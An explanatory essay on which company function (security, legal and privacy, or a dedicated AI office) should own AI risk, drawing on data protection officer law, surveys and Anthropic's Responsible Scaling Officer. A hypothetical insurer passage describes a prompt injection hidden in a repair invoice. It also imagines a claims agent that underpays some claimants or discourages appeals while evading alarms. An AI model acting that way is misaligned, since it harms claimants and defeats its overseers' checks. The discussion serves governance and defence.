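# Which internal function should own AI risk, judged by the data protection officer precedent

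## What a data protection officer does, and who holds AI risk today

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence have to decide who internally is responsible for the harm it may cause. There is no settled practice. Some have given the job to the security team, the lawyers or the privacy staff, and a few have set up a new office. At companies that build AI models, the researchers are another candidate. The nearest precedent is data protection, where companies had to assign responsibility for an earlier risk that cut across departments, the mishandling of personal data. European law required many of them to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). American companies more often created a role of their own design, the chief privacy officer (CPO). Regulators, courts and scholars have since examined both roles closely.

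The question becomes practical when a new AI model is ready for release but, for example, an engineer thinks the safety tests were inadequate or a lawyer cannot tell where the training data came from. The company then needs to know whose doubts can delay the release, whose are only recorded, and who is accountable if the doubts prove right.

### Owning a risk and overseeing it

A person or department owns a risk when it is accountable for decisions about that risk, including whether to stop the activity that creates it. An overseer instead checks, advises on and reports on other people's decisions. They may know more about the risk than the owner and still have no power to stop the activity.

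Large companies already have a vocabulary for dividing responsibility for risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, promotes a scheme long known as the three lines of defence, and published the current version on July 8, 2026. As *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises it, the first line is the managers and operating staff who own a risk and deal with it day to day. The second line is the specialist departments that guide, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent opinion on the whole arrangement and takes no management decisions. The institute dropped "defence" from the name because critics pointed out that businesses succeed only by taking risks, according to GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. Bank regulators had already adopted the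 older phrase, and some still use it.

At a bank that lends to small firms, for example, the lending department is the first line. Its loan officers choose the borrowers, and its head answers for the loans that go bad. The credit risk department, in the second line, caps how much the bank may lend to any one industry and questions loans that come near the cap. Some months later, internal audit, the third line, samples loan files and tells the board whether the lenders kept to the caps and whether the credit risk department noticed any breaches.

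On paper, the lending department owns the risk of bad loans and the other two oversee it, but in practice ownership can shift. If the credit risk department can refuse a loan and the head of lending cannot overrule it, the credit risk department is making decisions about the risk and owns a share of it, whatever the organisation chart shows. The same test applies to AI. An office with "safety" or "governance" in its title may have a veto over releases or may only write opinions about them, and the title does not show which.

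### The data protection officer in European law

The DPO is a clear example of an overseer whom the law deliberately prevents from owning anything. EU institutions have had DPOs since 2002, according to EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises those institutions. Some member states also had an equivalent role before the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) extended it to the whole Union in Articles 37 to 39. By 2023, more than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO, according to EDPB's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the board of Europe's data protection authorities.

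Article 37 of the GDPR requires public authorities, except courts acting in their judicial capacity, to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). It also requires one in any organisation whose core activities involve regular and systematic large-scale monitoring of people, or large-scale handling of especially sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions. Other organisations may appoint a DPO voluntarily. National law can extend the duty to more organisations, as German law does, according to Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*. The DPO needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and can be an employee or an outside contractor. A group of companies may share one DPO if every site can reach that person easily.

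Article 38 sets out the DPO's position, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. A private hospital group wants to buy an AI system to rank patients by urgency. The group has a DPO because it handles health data on a large scale.

- **Early involvement.** The hospital must bring the DPO in "properly and in a timely manner" on every issue that touches personal data. Sending over the signed contract for comment would not do.
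- **Resources and access.** The hospital must supply what the DPO needs for the work, open its data and its systems to inspection, and help the DPO keep their expertise up to date.
- **Freedom from instructions.** Nobody at the hospital may tell the DPO what to conclude about the ranking system. Nor may the hospital dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing the job.
- **A line to the top.** The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, so the head of IT cannot filter an awkward opinion on its way up.
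- **No conflict of interest.** The DPO may hold another post as well, but not one that would mean judging their own decisions. If the hospital's head of IT chose the ranking system, that same person cannot also be the DPO who assesses it.

Patients may also write to the DPO directly about their data, and the DPO owes confidentiality in the work.

Article 39 lists the DPO's tasks. The DPO informs and advises the organisation and its staff about their legal duties and monitors whether they comply, including through staff training, audits and how the organisation divides responsibilities. When asked, the DPO advises on the impact assessment, a written analysis of a planned system's risks that the law requires before certain kinds of processing begin. The DPO also cooperates with the supervisory authority, the public regulator, and serves as its contact point. The DPO must weigh the risk of each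 operation in all of these tasks, so the hospital's DPO would spend more time on the ranking system than on the staff newsletter.

The regulation gives the DPO no veto. According to Helbing's commentary, the officer monitors and advises but cannot issue instructions or enforce anything. The three articles don't oblige the hospital to follow the DPO's advice, so the board could switch on the ranking system even after the DPO had told it in writing that the system was unlawful.

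The hospital cannot pass the blame to its DPO. The GDPR places responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the DPO is not personally liable when the controller breaks the law. The EDPS makes the same point about EU institutions, which are covered by a related law with nearly identical rules. A head of unit may run a data operation in practice, but does so on behalf of the institution, which bears the legal responsibility. In the three lines model, the DPO fits most naturally in the second line.

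The drafters withheld the power to approve or forbid systems to keep the DPO independent. A DPO with that power would become one of a system's decision-makers and would then have to monitor their own decisions, which the conflict rule exists to prevent. The drafters also gave the DPO a right that most internal advisers lack. Under Article 39, the DPO may consult the supervisory authority on any matter where that seems appropriate, and a board that ignores its DPO has to take that into account.

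The protection against dismissal covers only the performance of a DPO's tasks, so an employer can still argue that it had some other ground. EU institutions follow a stricter rule. Their DPOs serve terms of three to five years, and an institution needs the EDPS's consent to end a term early. The guidance for those institutions also expects DPOs to understand algorithmic systems as well as the law, so regulators already treat AI as part of the DPO's field, at least where personal data are involved. Employers don't always follow the rules. The EDPB found that some DPOs lacked resources and others received instructions despite the ban on instructing them.

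### The chief privacy officer

A chief privacy officer (CPO) is a manager. American law mostly leaves the role undefined, so the employer decides the CPO's authority, staff size, reporting line and length of appointment. A CPO can therefore own a risk. A company may let its CPO make the final decision on whether a product ships, which it could not safely do with a DPO. It may also tell its CPO to drop an objection, because the United States has no general equivalent of Article 38 to prevent this.

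Employers define the chief privacy officer's job, and many have expanded it to include AI governance, meaning the policies, reviews and committees through which a company controls its use of AI. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the profession's membership body. Among the chief privacy officers who answered, 69% had acquired extra responsibility for AI governance, the same share had taken on data governance and data ethics, and 37% had taken on compliance with cybersecurity rules. IBM asked its Chief Privacy Office to see that staff developed and deployed AI responsibly, and eventually renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

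The two roles often coexist, since an American company with many European customers may need a DPO as well. In the same survey, about 70% of respondents in European organisations reported at least one DPO, with an average of three to four working full time. For organisations headquartered in North America, 40% reported at least one, and the average was less than one full-time DPO.

The precedent gives a company two models for assigning AI risk. The DPO has legal protection but no power to make decisions, while the CPO can have a great deal of power, but only for as long as the employer allows it.

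### The risks that compete for attention

AI risk includes five kinds of danger, which call for different expertise. Misuse is harm that people do with a working system, for instance by getting it to write malicious software. Misalignment occurs when the system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Intrusion covers attacks on the system, such as stealing the model, corrupting its training data, or hiding instructions in a document so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. The fourth danger is unfair or unlawful decisions, as when a hiring tool marks down applicants of one sex; the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk for reasons like this. The fifth is loss of privacy, which AI can make harder to prevent. A company can delete a customer's record from a database, but if it has already trained a model on that record, removing the traces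 may mean training the model again.

Work on these dangers competes for the same budget and managers before the same launch date, and each department tends to recognise the dangers it already knows. In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, the privacy consultant Troester-Falk tries to divide the work among functions. Security tests for hidden instructions, model theft and corrupted data. Data scientists test for bias, although privacy staff may help write the requirement that somebody run those tests. Engineering handles controls on systems that act on their own. The division follows the principle that identifying a necessary control "is not the same as owning the implementation". This is again the distinction between overseeing and owning, drawn here by someone who watches privacy teams absorb work because no one else has claimed it. The scheme does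 not mention misalignment by name, which is understandable in advice for companies that mostly buy their AI but would be a serious gap in a company that trains its own.

### Who holds AI governance in ordinary companies

Most of the available figures come from the IAPP, which surveyed its members in April and May 2024. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories responded. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), produced with Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software, breaks down the answers by the function with primary responsibility for AI governance.

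| Function | Share of respondents naming it | Senior AI governance employee most often reports to | AI governance budget under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | General counsel (34%) | 66% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | General counsel (56%) | 66% |
| IT | 17% | Chief information officer (43%) | 65% |
| Data governance | 10% | Chief executive (24%) | 48% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | General counsel or chief compliance officer (26% each) | 61% |
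| Security | 5% | Chief information security officer (29%) | 71% |

The remaining answers were spread across risk management, executive leadership, product development and a few other functions. Very few organisations had a stand-alone AI department. Budgets were small whichever function led, and 64% of respondents thought theirs was insufficient.

In the IAPP report, the privacy function has primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organisations. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, an interview in an advertising trade publication, gives the figure as 67%. In the IAPP report, 67% is the share of respondents who felt confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, counting only organisations where privacy leads on AI governance. Among all respondents, the share was 52%. A misreading is by far the most likely explanation, because an infographic that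 the IAPP issued with the report prints the 67% next to the words "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function", and the trade article's wording is nearly identical.

Even the 22% figure for privacy is probably too high. The IAPP's report on the same survey explains that it surveyed its own members, so a company with no privacy staff had little chance of being included. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, concedes in the AdExchanger interview that asking privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". A survey of security chiefs might well put security above 5%, a figure based on just 24 organisations. The data are also more than two years old. The IAPP surveyed its members again in spring 2025, but the public summary in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) gives no new breakdown by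 function.

A second difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. "Primary responsibility for AI governance" could mean the power to stop a project, or the job of looking after the policy and chairing the meetings. The case studies in the IAPP report suggest that it often means something closer to the second. At Mastercard, a central team screens AI projects and sends the potentially high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer chair jointly. The team and the council then advise the business functions on how they must reduce the risk. This is strong oversight, and it may amount to a veto when the advisers are senior enough, but the report does not describe the privacy office as owning the risk. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department runs daily AI governance, while a steering committee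 makes the key decisions on the use of AI.

The IAPP goes further and concludes that privacy, or ethics and compliance, is likely the better choice to lead. It bases this on the 74% of respondents who were confident of complying with the AI Act where ethics and compliance led, and the 67% where privacy did, against 36% for IT. These figures are weak evidence because respondents were rating their own organisations, and many were rating their own department. Company size also confounds the comparison. Companies that put ethics and compliance in charge had an average of 43,460 employees, against 24,565 in the whole sample, and large companies have more money for compliance of every kind. Confidence about complying with one statute is also a poor measure of whether anybody would notice that a model was misaligned or had been stolen.

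Which function holds the job often depends on the organisation's history. The IAPP found that the senior AI governance employee usually reports through the normal chain of command in whichever function leads. It suspected that executives also place AI governance in departments they already control. At Randstad, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice, in 2018, that more advanced analytics might raise legal problems, and it brought in IT. When the chief technology officer later left, the programme shifted from IT towards privacy and compliance.

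## The case for an existing function: security, or legal and privacy

At Randstad, AI governance went to the department that had noticed the problem first. Many practitioners would defend that outcome, arguing that a company should give AI risk to an existing function, either security or legal and privacy, because that function can act from the first day, unlike a new office.

### What an established function already has

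Established functions such as security, legal and privacy have already solved the problems a new office would face. A new office would have to win a budget, hire people and persuade other departments to send it their plans. If a product manager ignored its advice in the first month, its head might not yet know anyone on the board well enough to complain.

Lawyers are in the best position to own AI risk. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (2026), with 1,049 participants in 43 countries, found that 84% of chief legal officers report directly to the chief executive, 79% almost always attend board meetings, and 64% oversee compliance. The association, which represents in-house lawyers, calls the chief legal officer the "central authority for non-financial risk". *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), a research summary from Schellman, an audit firm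 that sells AI assessments, found that only 54% of organisations regularly report on AI governance to their board or its equivalent. A chief legal officer who owned AI risk would usually already be at the board meeting to report on it.

The head of security, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO), has less access to top management but is gaining more. In larger companies, 47% of CISOs held executive-level titles in 2025, up from 33% in 2023, according to a survey of 662 CISOs by IANS Research and Artico Search reported in MSSP Alert's *CISOs Rise in Rank as Cyber Risk Reaches the Boardroom*.

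Existing staff may also have their colleagues' trust. Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function* draws on almost a hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other privacy professionals in five countries. Privacy officials in US federal agencies said that an impact assessment goes through many rounds, so whoever runs it has to work with the lawyers, managers and engineers while they are still shaping the project. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one said. Mulligan and Bamberger concluded that this daily work "requires trusted insider status, not independence", which directly challenges the thinking behind the DPO.

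Mulligan and Bamberger's finding gives only limited support to the case for legal ownership. They thought that privacy-trained employees spread through the business units did this work best, because colleagues saw them as part of the team. Those colleagues may see a central legal department as just as much of an outsider as a new AI office.

A further weakness is that existing staff and budgets are already committed to other work. In the IANS and Artico survey, 52% of CISOs said their duties were growing faster than their resources, and the pressure was worst in smaller organisations. Among chief legal officers, 35% named budget and resource constraints as the top barrier to success, and 63% expected their headcount to stay the same. More of them cited barriers to growth and expansion as a concern (20%) than litigation or data privacy (4% each). A chief legal officer may have enough authority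 to manage AI risk but very little time to do it.

### Security's claim

Security staff assume that someone will try to make a system do harm, whereas most departments check that a product works for honest customers. They look for ways a product could be misused, and they keep looking after launch because attacks continue. Large companies keep some security staff on call day and night, with rehearsed procedures for cutting off a machine that an intruder has taken over.

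CISOs emphasize speed. One at a large American drug company told the consultancy Deloitte that in the past, "if a vulnerability got introduced, you had at least weeks", but that this was now shrinking to hours. Another, at a healthcare company, said that a company that tried to prevent every compromise would struggle to do business. The aim should be to detect a compromise quickly, contain it and remove it. This approach suits AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or making payments with little human supervision. An agent that goes wrong can do a great deal of damage between monthly meetings of a governance committee.

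The security team also usually decides who and what gets the accounts and permissions that an agent needs to act inside a company. It can therefore stop an agent directly by revoking its access, while a lawyer has to ask someone else to do it.

The argument applies to misalignment too. Measures that limit what a dishonest employee can do, such as narrow permissions, activity logs and alarms for odd behaviour, would also restrict a misaligned agent, and companies can use them without knowing its motives. Deloitte advises companies to watch their agents for attempts to gain extra privileges, unusual data access and departures from the agent's goal.

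In a hypothetical example, a home insurer's claims department wants to buy an agent that reads claimants' emails and pays small claims without a human decision. Under the kind of programme Deloitte recommends, security would handle the agent roughly as follows.

1. The claims department asks for accounts so that the agent can open the claims mailbox and the payment system. This request is security's first notice. Security adds the agent to its inventory and records a business owner, a technical owner and someone to oversee the risk.
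2. Security staff work out how someone could abuse the agent. A claimant might hide an instruction to approve the claim in the text of a repair invoice, or a thief might steal the agent's password.
3. They restrict the agent to what the job needs. It can read the claims mailbox but no personnel files, and a person must approve any payment above £500.
4. Testers attack the agent. Staff also rehearse a failure, such as a run of unauthorised payments, and time how long it takes them to revoke its access.
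5. Security decides which events will pause the agent automatically, a sudden jump in payments for example, and who may restart it.
6. The CISO confirms that the controls work. The head of claims accepts the remaining risk and switches the agent on.

Suppose the agent pays less to claimants who write poor English. It logs in with a valid password, opens only permitted files, keeps every payment under £500 and sets off no alarm. None of the six steps checks whether the payments are fair, or whether the vendor may train its next model on claimants' emails. The steps would also miss some misalignment, because an alarm for unusual behaviour works only if somebody has defined what is usual. If the insurer rates the agent on how fast it closes claims, an agent that talks claimants out of appealing will look like a success.

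Deloitte does not give security the whole risk. It expects the CISO's role to become "less about owning those risks and more about orchestrating how they are managed", which is why the head of claims makes the final decision in step six. A bolder version would make security own part of the risk by letting the CISO keep the agent switched off until satisfied.

### Whom the security chief should answer to

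Giving AI risk to security leaves open whom security should report to, which companies were debating long before they bought AI agents. IANS Research's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) describes how the CISO role usually develops. First, a few people in IT operations begin to specialise in security. They become a recognised group under an IT manager, and later the company appoints a CISO under the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT. Eventually the CISO may become the CIO's equal and report to someone else. Most companies have not reached that last stage. In the IANS and Artico survey, 64% of CISOs reported to an IT executive and 36% to someone outside IT, such as the chief executive or the general counsel.

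The case for moving security out of IT rests on a conflict of interest. A CIO wants new systems running on time and within budget, and a CISO often has reasons to delay them. If the CISO works for the CIO, the CIO can overrule the CISO's objections, and the board may never hear about it. However, security staff who leave IT can lose contact with the people who install software fixes.

After a data breach, the retailer Target hired a new security chief to report to its CIO. Some security experts objected, and John Pescatore replied that there was "zero real-world correlation" between that reporting line and better or worse security. CSO's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), a trade magazine column, disputed this in an early attempt to measure the difference. It used a survey of more than 9,000 respondents that the magazine had run with PwC and *CIO* magazine. Organisations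 whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The previous year's survey found a difference in the same direction.

Pescatore was wrong that no correlation existed, at least in this survey. But the reporting line may not have caused the difference. A chief executive who cares about security is more likely both to want the CISO reporting to them directly and to pay for good defences. The respondents also supplied their own loss figures, and a badly defended company may not know everything it has lost.

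Later academic work also favours independence from IT, but has similar measurement problems. *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) found that CISOs who reported independently of IT had better relations with internal audit. Better relations were associated with more reported control weaknesses and more detected security incidents. The study treats these increases as a sign of effective security, which is reasonable because weaknesses must be reported before they can be fixed. A plain count of incidents can therefore make a company that is better at detecting them look less secure.

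Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, studied profit in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies. Firms with greater awareness of security threats tended to have lower operating income, presumably because security costs money. The link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. For chief digital officers, who lead a company's adoption of new technology, Gao found an advantage in reporting inside IT. One possible reading is that reporting inside IT helps people who build systems but hinders people who check them. Gao described guidance on where CISOs should report as scant and cited only one earlier study of the subject.

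These results concern losses, detection or profit, and none covers whether a CISO outside IT gets a bigger budget. The evidence is thin, but it tends to support making the CISO independent of the technology chief.

The same conflict arises over AI. In 42% of the organisations that Schellman surveyed, the CIO or head of IT decides which AI tools to buy and adopt, and in most organisations whoever makes that decision also answers for the results. Schellman warns that people who assess their own decisions have an incentive to call them low-risk. European regulators have had the same worry about compliance chiefs who double as DPOs. Someone needs to challenge the CIO, and a CISO who works for the CIO is badly placed to do it.

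Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had already moved security out of IT when hackers stole data on 148 million people in 2017. According to Crowell's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, a law firm's summary of the congressional investigation, Equifax's security chief reported to the chief legal officer, and the investigators blamed the split between security and IT for an "accountability gap". The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) describes a gap between developing IT policy and carrying it out, which kept the company from putting security measures in place promptly. Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire. One had lapsed 19 months earlier, so the company could not see the data leaving.

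Equifax moved security under legal because of a personality conflict between its security chief and the CIO of the time about ten years earlier, according to an account quoted by Krebs on Security (2018). The aim was to separate the two, not to make security independent, and their successors never reversed the change. After the breach, the company made its security chief report to the chief executive. This precedent counts against giving AI risk to legal while engineers in other departments run the systems, because legal can write a sound policy and never learn that nobody has carried it out.

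### The claim of legal and privacy

Privacy staff can argue that much of AI governance is work they already do, whereas Equifax's lawyers had taken in a technical function that bore little resemblance to their own work. Troester-Falk, the consultant who sorted AI tasks among functions, says privacy "is not entering AI governance as a newcomer" and lists examples. Privacy teams have long enforced purpose limitation, the rule that a company should use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for. They have also reviewed decisions for fairness and for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral burdens one group more than others. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, began a project on fair algorithmic decisions in 2015, and a year later the US Federal Trade Commission applied disparate impact analysis to algorithms under existing civil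 rights law.

Companies often act on the same view. The IAPP found that organisations that build AI governance out of a privacy programme tend to add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments.

Lawyers and privacy staff can also cite penalties to the board, whereas a CISO warns of an attack that may never come. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the EU's AI Act goes up to 7% for the practices it bans. Executives will understand those numbers even if they don't follow the technical argument.

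At the imaginary insurer, the legal and privacy teams would first hear of the claims agent when the purchasing department sent them the vendor's contract. A privacy analyst would send the claims department a short intake form about which personal data the agent uses, why, who else receives it and how long the insurer keeps it. Claims emails contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, so the answers would probably lead to a full impact assessment. The analyst would then work with claims staff and engineers to write down what could go wrong for claimants and what would reduce the risk.

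Meanwhile a lawyer would negotiate with the vendor, perhaps to stop it training its models on the emails. The finished assessment might require the data scientists to test for bias before launch and the claims department to let refused claimants appeal to a person. If the insurer had a DPO, the DPO would give an opinion. The chief privacy officer or general counsel would then sign, and the team would file the assessment in case a regulator later asked to see it. This routine would probably catch the agent that underpays people with poor English, if somebody ran the bias test properly.

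A privacy team can learn to ask several questions that a standard privacy form still omits. Troester-Falk offers one about claimants who want their data removed: "What does deletion mean for this system and how can the answer be demonstrated?" Others concern where the training data came from, how often the vendor changes the model, and how purpose limitation applies when one general-purpose model serves many products.

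A harder problem is that the form starts by asking what personal data a system uses. Suppose the insurer's engineers want an agent that writes and installs software and touches no personal data. They answer "none" and the review ends, even though the agent could bring down the whole payment system. The same problem arises with a model that can help somebody write malicious software, because the danger doesn't depend on whose data the model handles. To review such systems, the privacy team would need a new form and people able to judge the answers.

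Both teams would miss some AI systems. Software vendors now add AI features to products that a company bought years ago, and these updates may not involve a new contract or a request for a new account. Only 69% of the organisations in Schellman's research were confident that they could govern AI in tools they had not built.

Troester-Falk advises privacy teams to sort the work under four headings rather than take on all of it: keep, learn, redirect and buy. Privacy staff keep the assessments they know how to run, learn enough about models to ask useful questions, and redirect technical work to the functions that can do it. The company buys what it cannot build in time, such as tools that monitor a model's behaviour, and privacy staff help judge whether a vendor's answers are credible. Redirecting often fails because the machine learning group is small and overloaded, or because nobody works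 on AI security. Privacy staff then absorb the work, which Troester-Falk warns "can dilute the privacy function over time". The article cites the IAPP salary survey, which found that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance duties by 2025–26.

In-house lawyers are less confident that they are suited to the role. In Lexology's *Who owns AI risk when nobody fully owns AI governance?*, a report on in-house legal teams, only 20% said legal was the primary owner of AI governance, and 72% named AI and technology literacy as their biggest capability gap. 13% felt prepared for upcoming AI regulation. Technology leaders don't seem to rely much on lawyers, either. In Deloitte's survey of 662 of them, 11% identified legal, compliance and risk as critical to achieving their objectives. If legal owned AI risk but engineers rarely consulted the lawyers, the lawyers would learn about problems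 late.

### Lawyers and written findings

The main objection to putting the legal department in charge of AI risk is that its lawyers are loyal to the company, and part of their job is to limit what it may have to pay. American law lets them keep some documents from an opponent in court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications that seek or give legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material that a lawyer, or an expert working for the lawyer, prepares in anticipation of a lawsuit. Lawyers who run the AI reviews may arrange them so that these protections apply, or so that the reviews produce little damaging material.

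Something similar has happened in cybersecurity, where lawyers often discourage written reports on data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. After a breach, a company's outside lawyers commonly direct the technical investigators, partly to strengthen a claim of legal privilege. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged the investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers said that avoiding reports had become more common since 2020, when a court ordered Capital One to hand one over.

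The lawyers kept recommendations off paper because of the risk of later lawsuits. If investigators recommend nine improvements in writing and the client makes three, a plaintiff can use the other six as evidence of negligence after the next breach. The investigators said that without a written report, the client's technical staff have no document to check their progress against or to show managers when they ask for money. The written record is also skewed toward companies that behaved well, because lawyers are more willing to commission a report in those cases.

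Most AI reviews take place before anything has gone wrong, so the study's findings on risk assessments before a breach are the closer comparison. Courts rarely treat such documents as privileged. Several lawyers therefore tried to prevent assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, and one removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" before the client saw the text. Another told the assessors to leave an especially bad report in draft. In their defence, the lawyers said that security vendors exaggerate to sell more services. Most interviewees also doubted that the fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from testing their security. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview in-house general counsel, who would be the likely owners of AI risk. In-house lawyers might behave differently from outside specialists because they have to live with the system afterwards.

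A case against Meta concerned research into harm from the company's own products, which is closer still to the testing of an AI model. In four internal documents at issue in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al*, Meta researchers discussed advice from company lawyers about studies of teenage users. The lawyers had advised them to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of the research, in some cases because government investigators might use it. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to hand the documents over. She found probable cause to apply the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct.

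The ruling has limits. Williams expressly left open whether Meta had committed any misconduct, and Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain Meta documents about its research on young users, according to Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged the District of Columbia's appeal court to reverse the Williams order, reported that the court let it stand in July because it saw no "clear and indisputable error". Finding no such error is far from endorsing the order, but the documents still describe the behaviour that critics of legal ownership fear, in a company with a large research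 staff.

Defenders of legal ownership reply that the law also makes other executives listen. The Williams order itself quotes an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". Privilege helps lawyers give such warnings, because an executive who expects confidentiality is more likely to describe a doubtful plan before carrying it out. Schwarcz and colleagues also report that lawyers can win money for security by presenting technical recommendations as matters of compliance and legal risk, and that one outside lawyer had taken such recommendations to a board meeting.

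The reply is valid but incomplete because, according to the same passage in the study, that leverage comes from recommendations in a formal report. A lawyer who keeps the findings oral loses much of the ability to persuade the board. In the insurer's case, written test results showing that the agent underpays some claimants would be both the best argument for fixing the agent and the best evidence for anyone who sued.

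The objection applies less to privacy teams than to lawyers who defend lawsuits. Data protection law requires companies to keep certain records, including impact assessments, and a regulator can ask for them. One lawyer in the study said that where the GDPR required documentation, the firm wrote a separate report and kept the privileged one apart. So a privacy team would leave some record of an AI review, though perhaps not the frankest one, particularly if the team's head reports to the general counsel.

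Lawyers are unlikely to give up the protection voluntarily. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) says companies can still keep investigations privileged despite some unfavourable rulings. Schwarcz and colleagues instead propose changing the law to protect the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer directs them, and in exchange to make companies disclose specified technical evidence. A similar rule for AI testing would remove one reason for putting lawyers in charge of it, because engineers could then write candid reports without a lawyer's supervision.

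## The case for a dedicated office

Splitting AI risk between security and the lawyers leaves some of it unassigned. At the imaginary insurer, security would not check whether the claims agent paid people fairly, and a coding agent that touched no personal data would pass the privacy team's form. Supporters of a dedicated office argue that AI risk crosses every department, so a company should give it to people who have no other work to put ahead of it.

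Sethaphanich and SchianodiCola make this argument to privacy professionals in *The case for treating AI governance as a standalone imperative*. Sethaphanich is an AI governance lawyer at McDonald's, and SchianodiCola advises Credo AI, whose software such offices would buy. They accept that many organisations now manage AI by adding it to privacy, security and compliance work. But they think that once an organisation uses enough AI, and especially once it uses agents, separate departments can no longer manage the risks, and a central function with its own staff becomes the "most sustainable and effective solution".

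Suppose the insurer's claims agent, coding agent and hiring software all run on the same vendor's model. Security reviewed the two agents, and the personnel department bought the hiring software. If the vendor changes the model, each department may notice something slightly odd in its own system, but only someone who keeps a single list of every AI system would see that one change had affected all three.

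### Two kinds of AI officer

Companies use the title "AI officer" for two quite different jobs. Some AI officers are executives who can approve or refuse a release. Others are advisers modelled on the data protection officer, who make no decisions but are protected from being silenced.

If a developer plans to release a model on Monday and the safety tests are still incomplete on Friday, an officer with power over releases can stop the release by refusing to sign. The officer then has to answer for the lost sales. If they sign instead, they will later have to judge whether their own approval was a mistake. A protected adviser can only write that the release would be unsafe. The board may go ahead anyway, but it may not dismiss the adviser for the opinion or order them to soften it, and the adviser may take the matter to a regulator.

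A company could appoint both, but under a rule like the DPO's ban on conflicts of interest it would need two people.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The best-documented AI officer with power to decide is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The post comes from Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original policy committed Anthropic to appoint an RSO and to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

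Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) six duties. The RSO approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it gets enough resources. The RSO also handles reports of possible breaches, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and proposes changes to it.

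The approval power works mainly through Risk Reports, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months.

1. The company's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft the report. It covers every model the public can use, and some that only staff can use.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
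3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report and the comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.
5. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival companies create much the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

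An officer who approves releases owns part of the risk. But the RSO shares that decision with the chief executive, and the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. If both must agree, either can block a release. In practice, a chief executive determined to go ahead might replace the RSO, because the policy's governance rules give the officer no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.

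Other employees get more protection. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report a breach of the policy, and staff can report to an executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on such reports.

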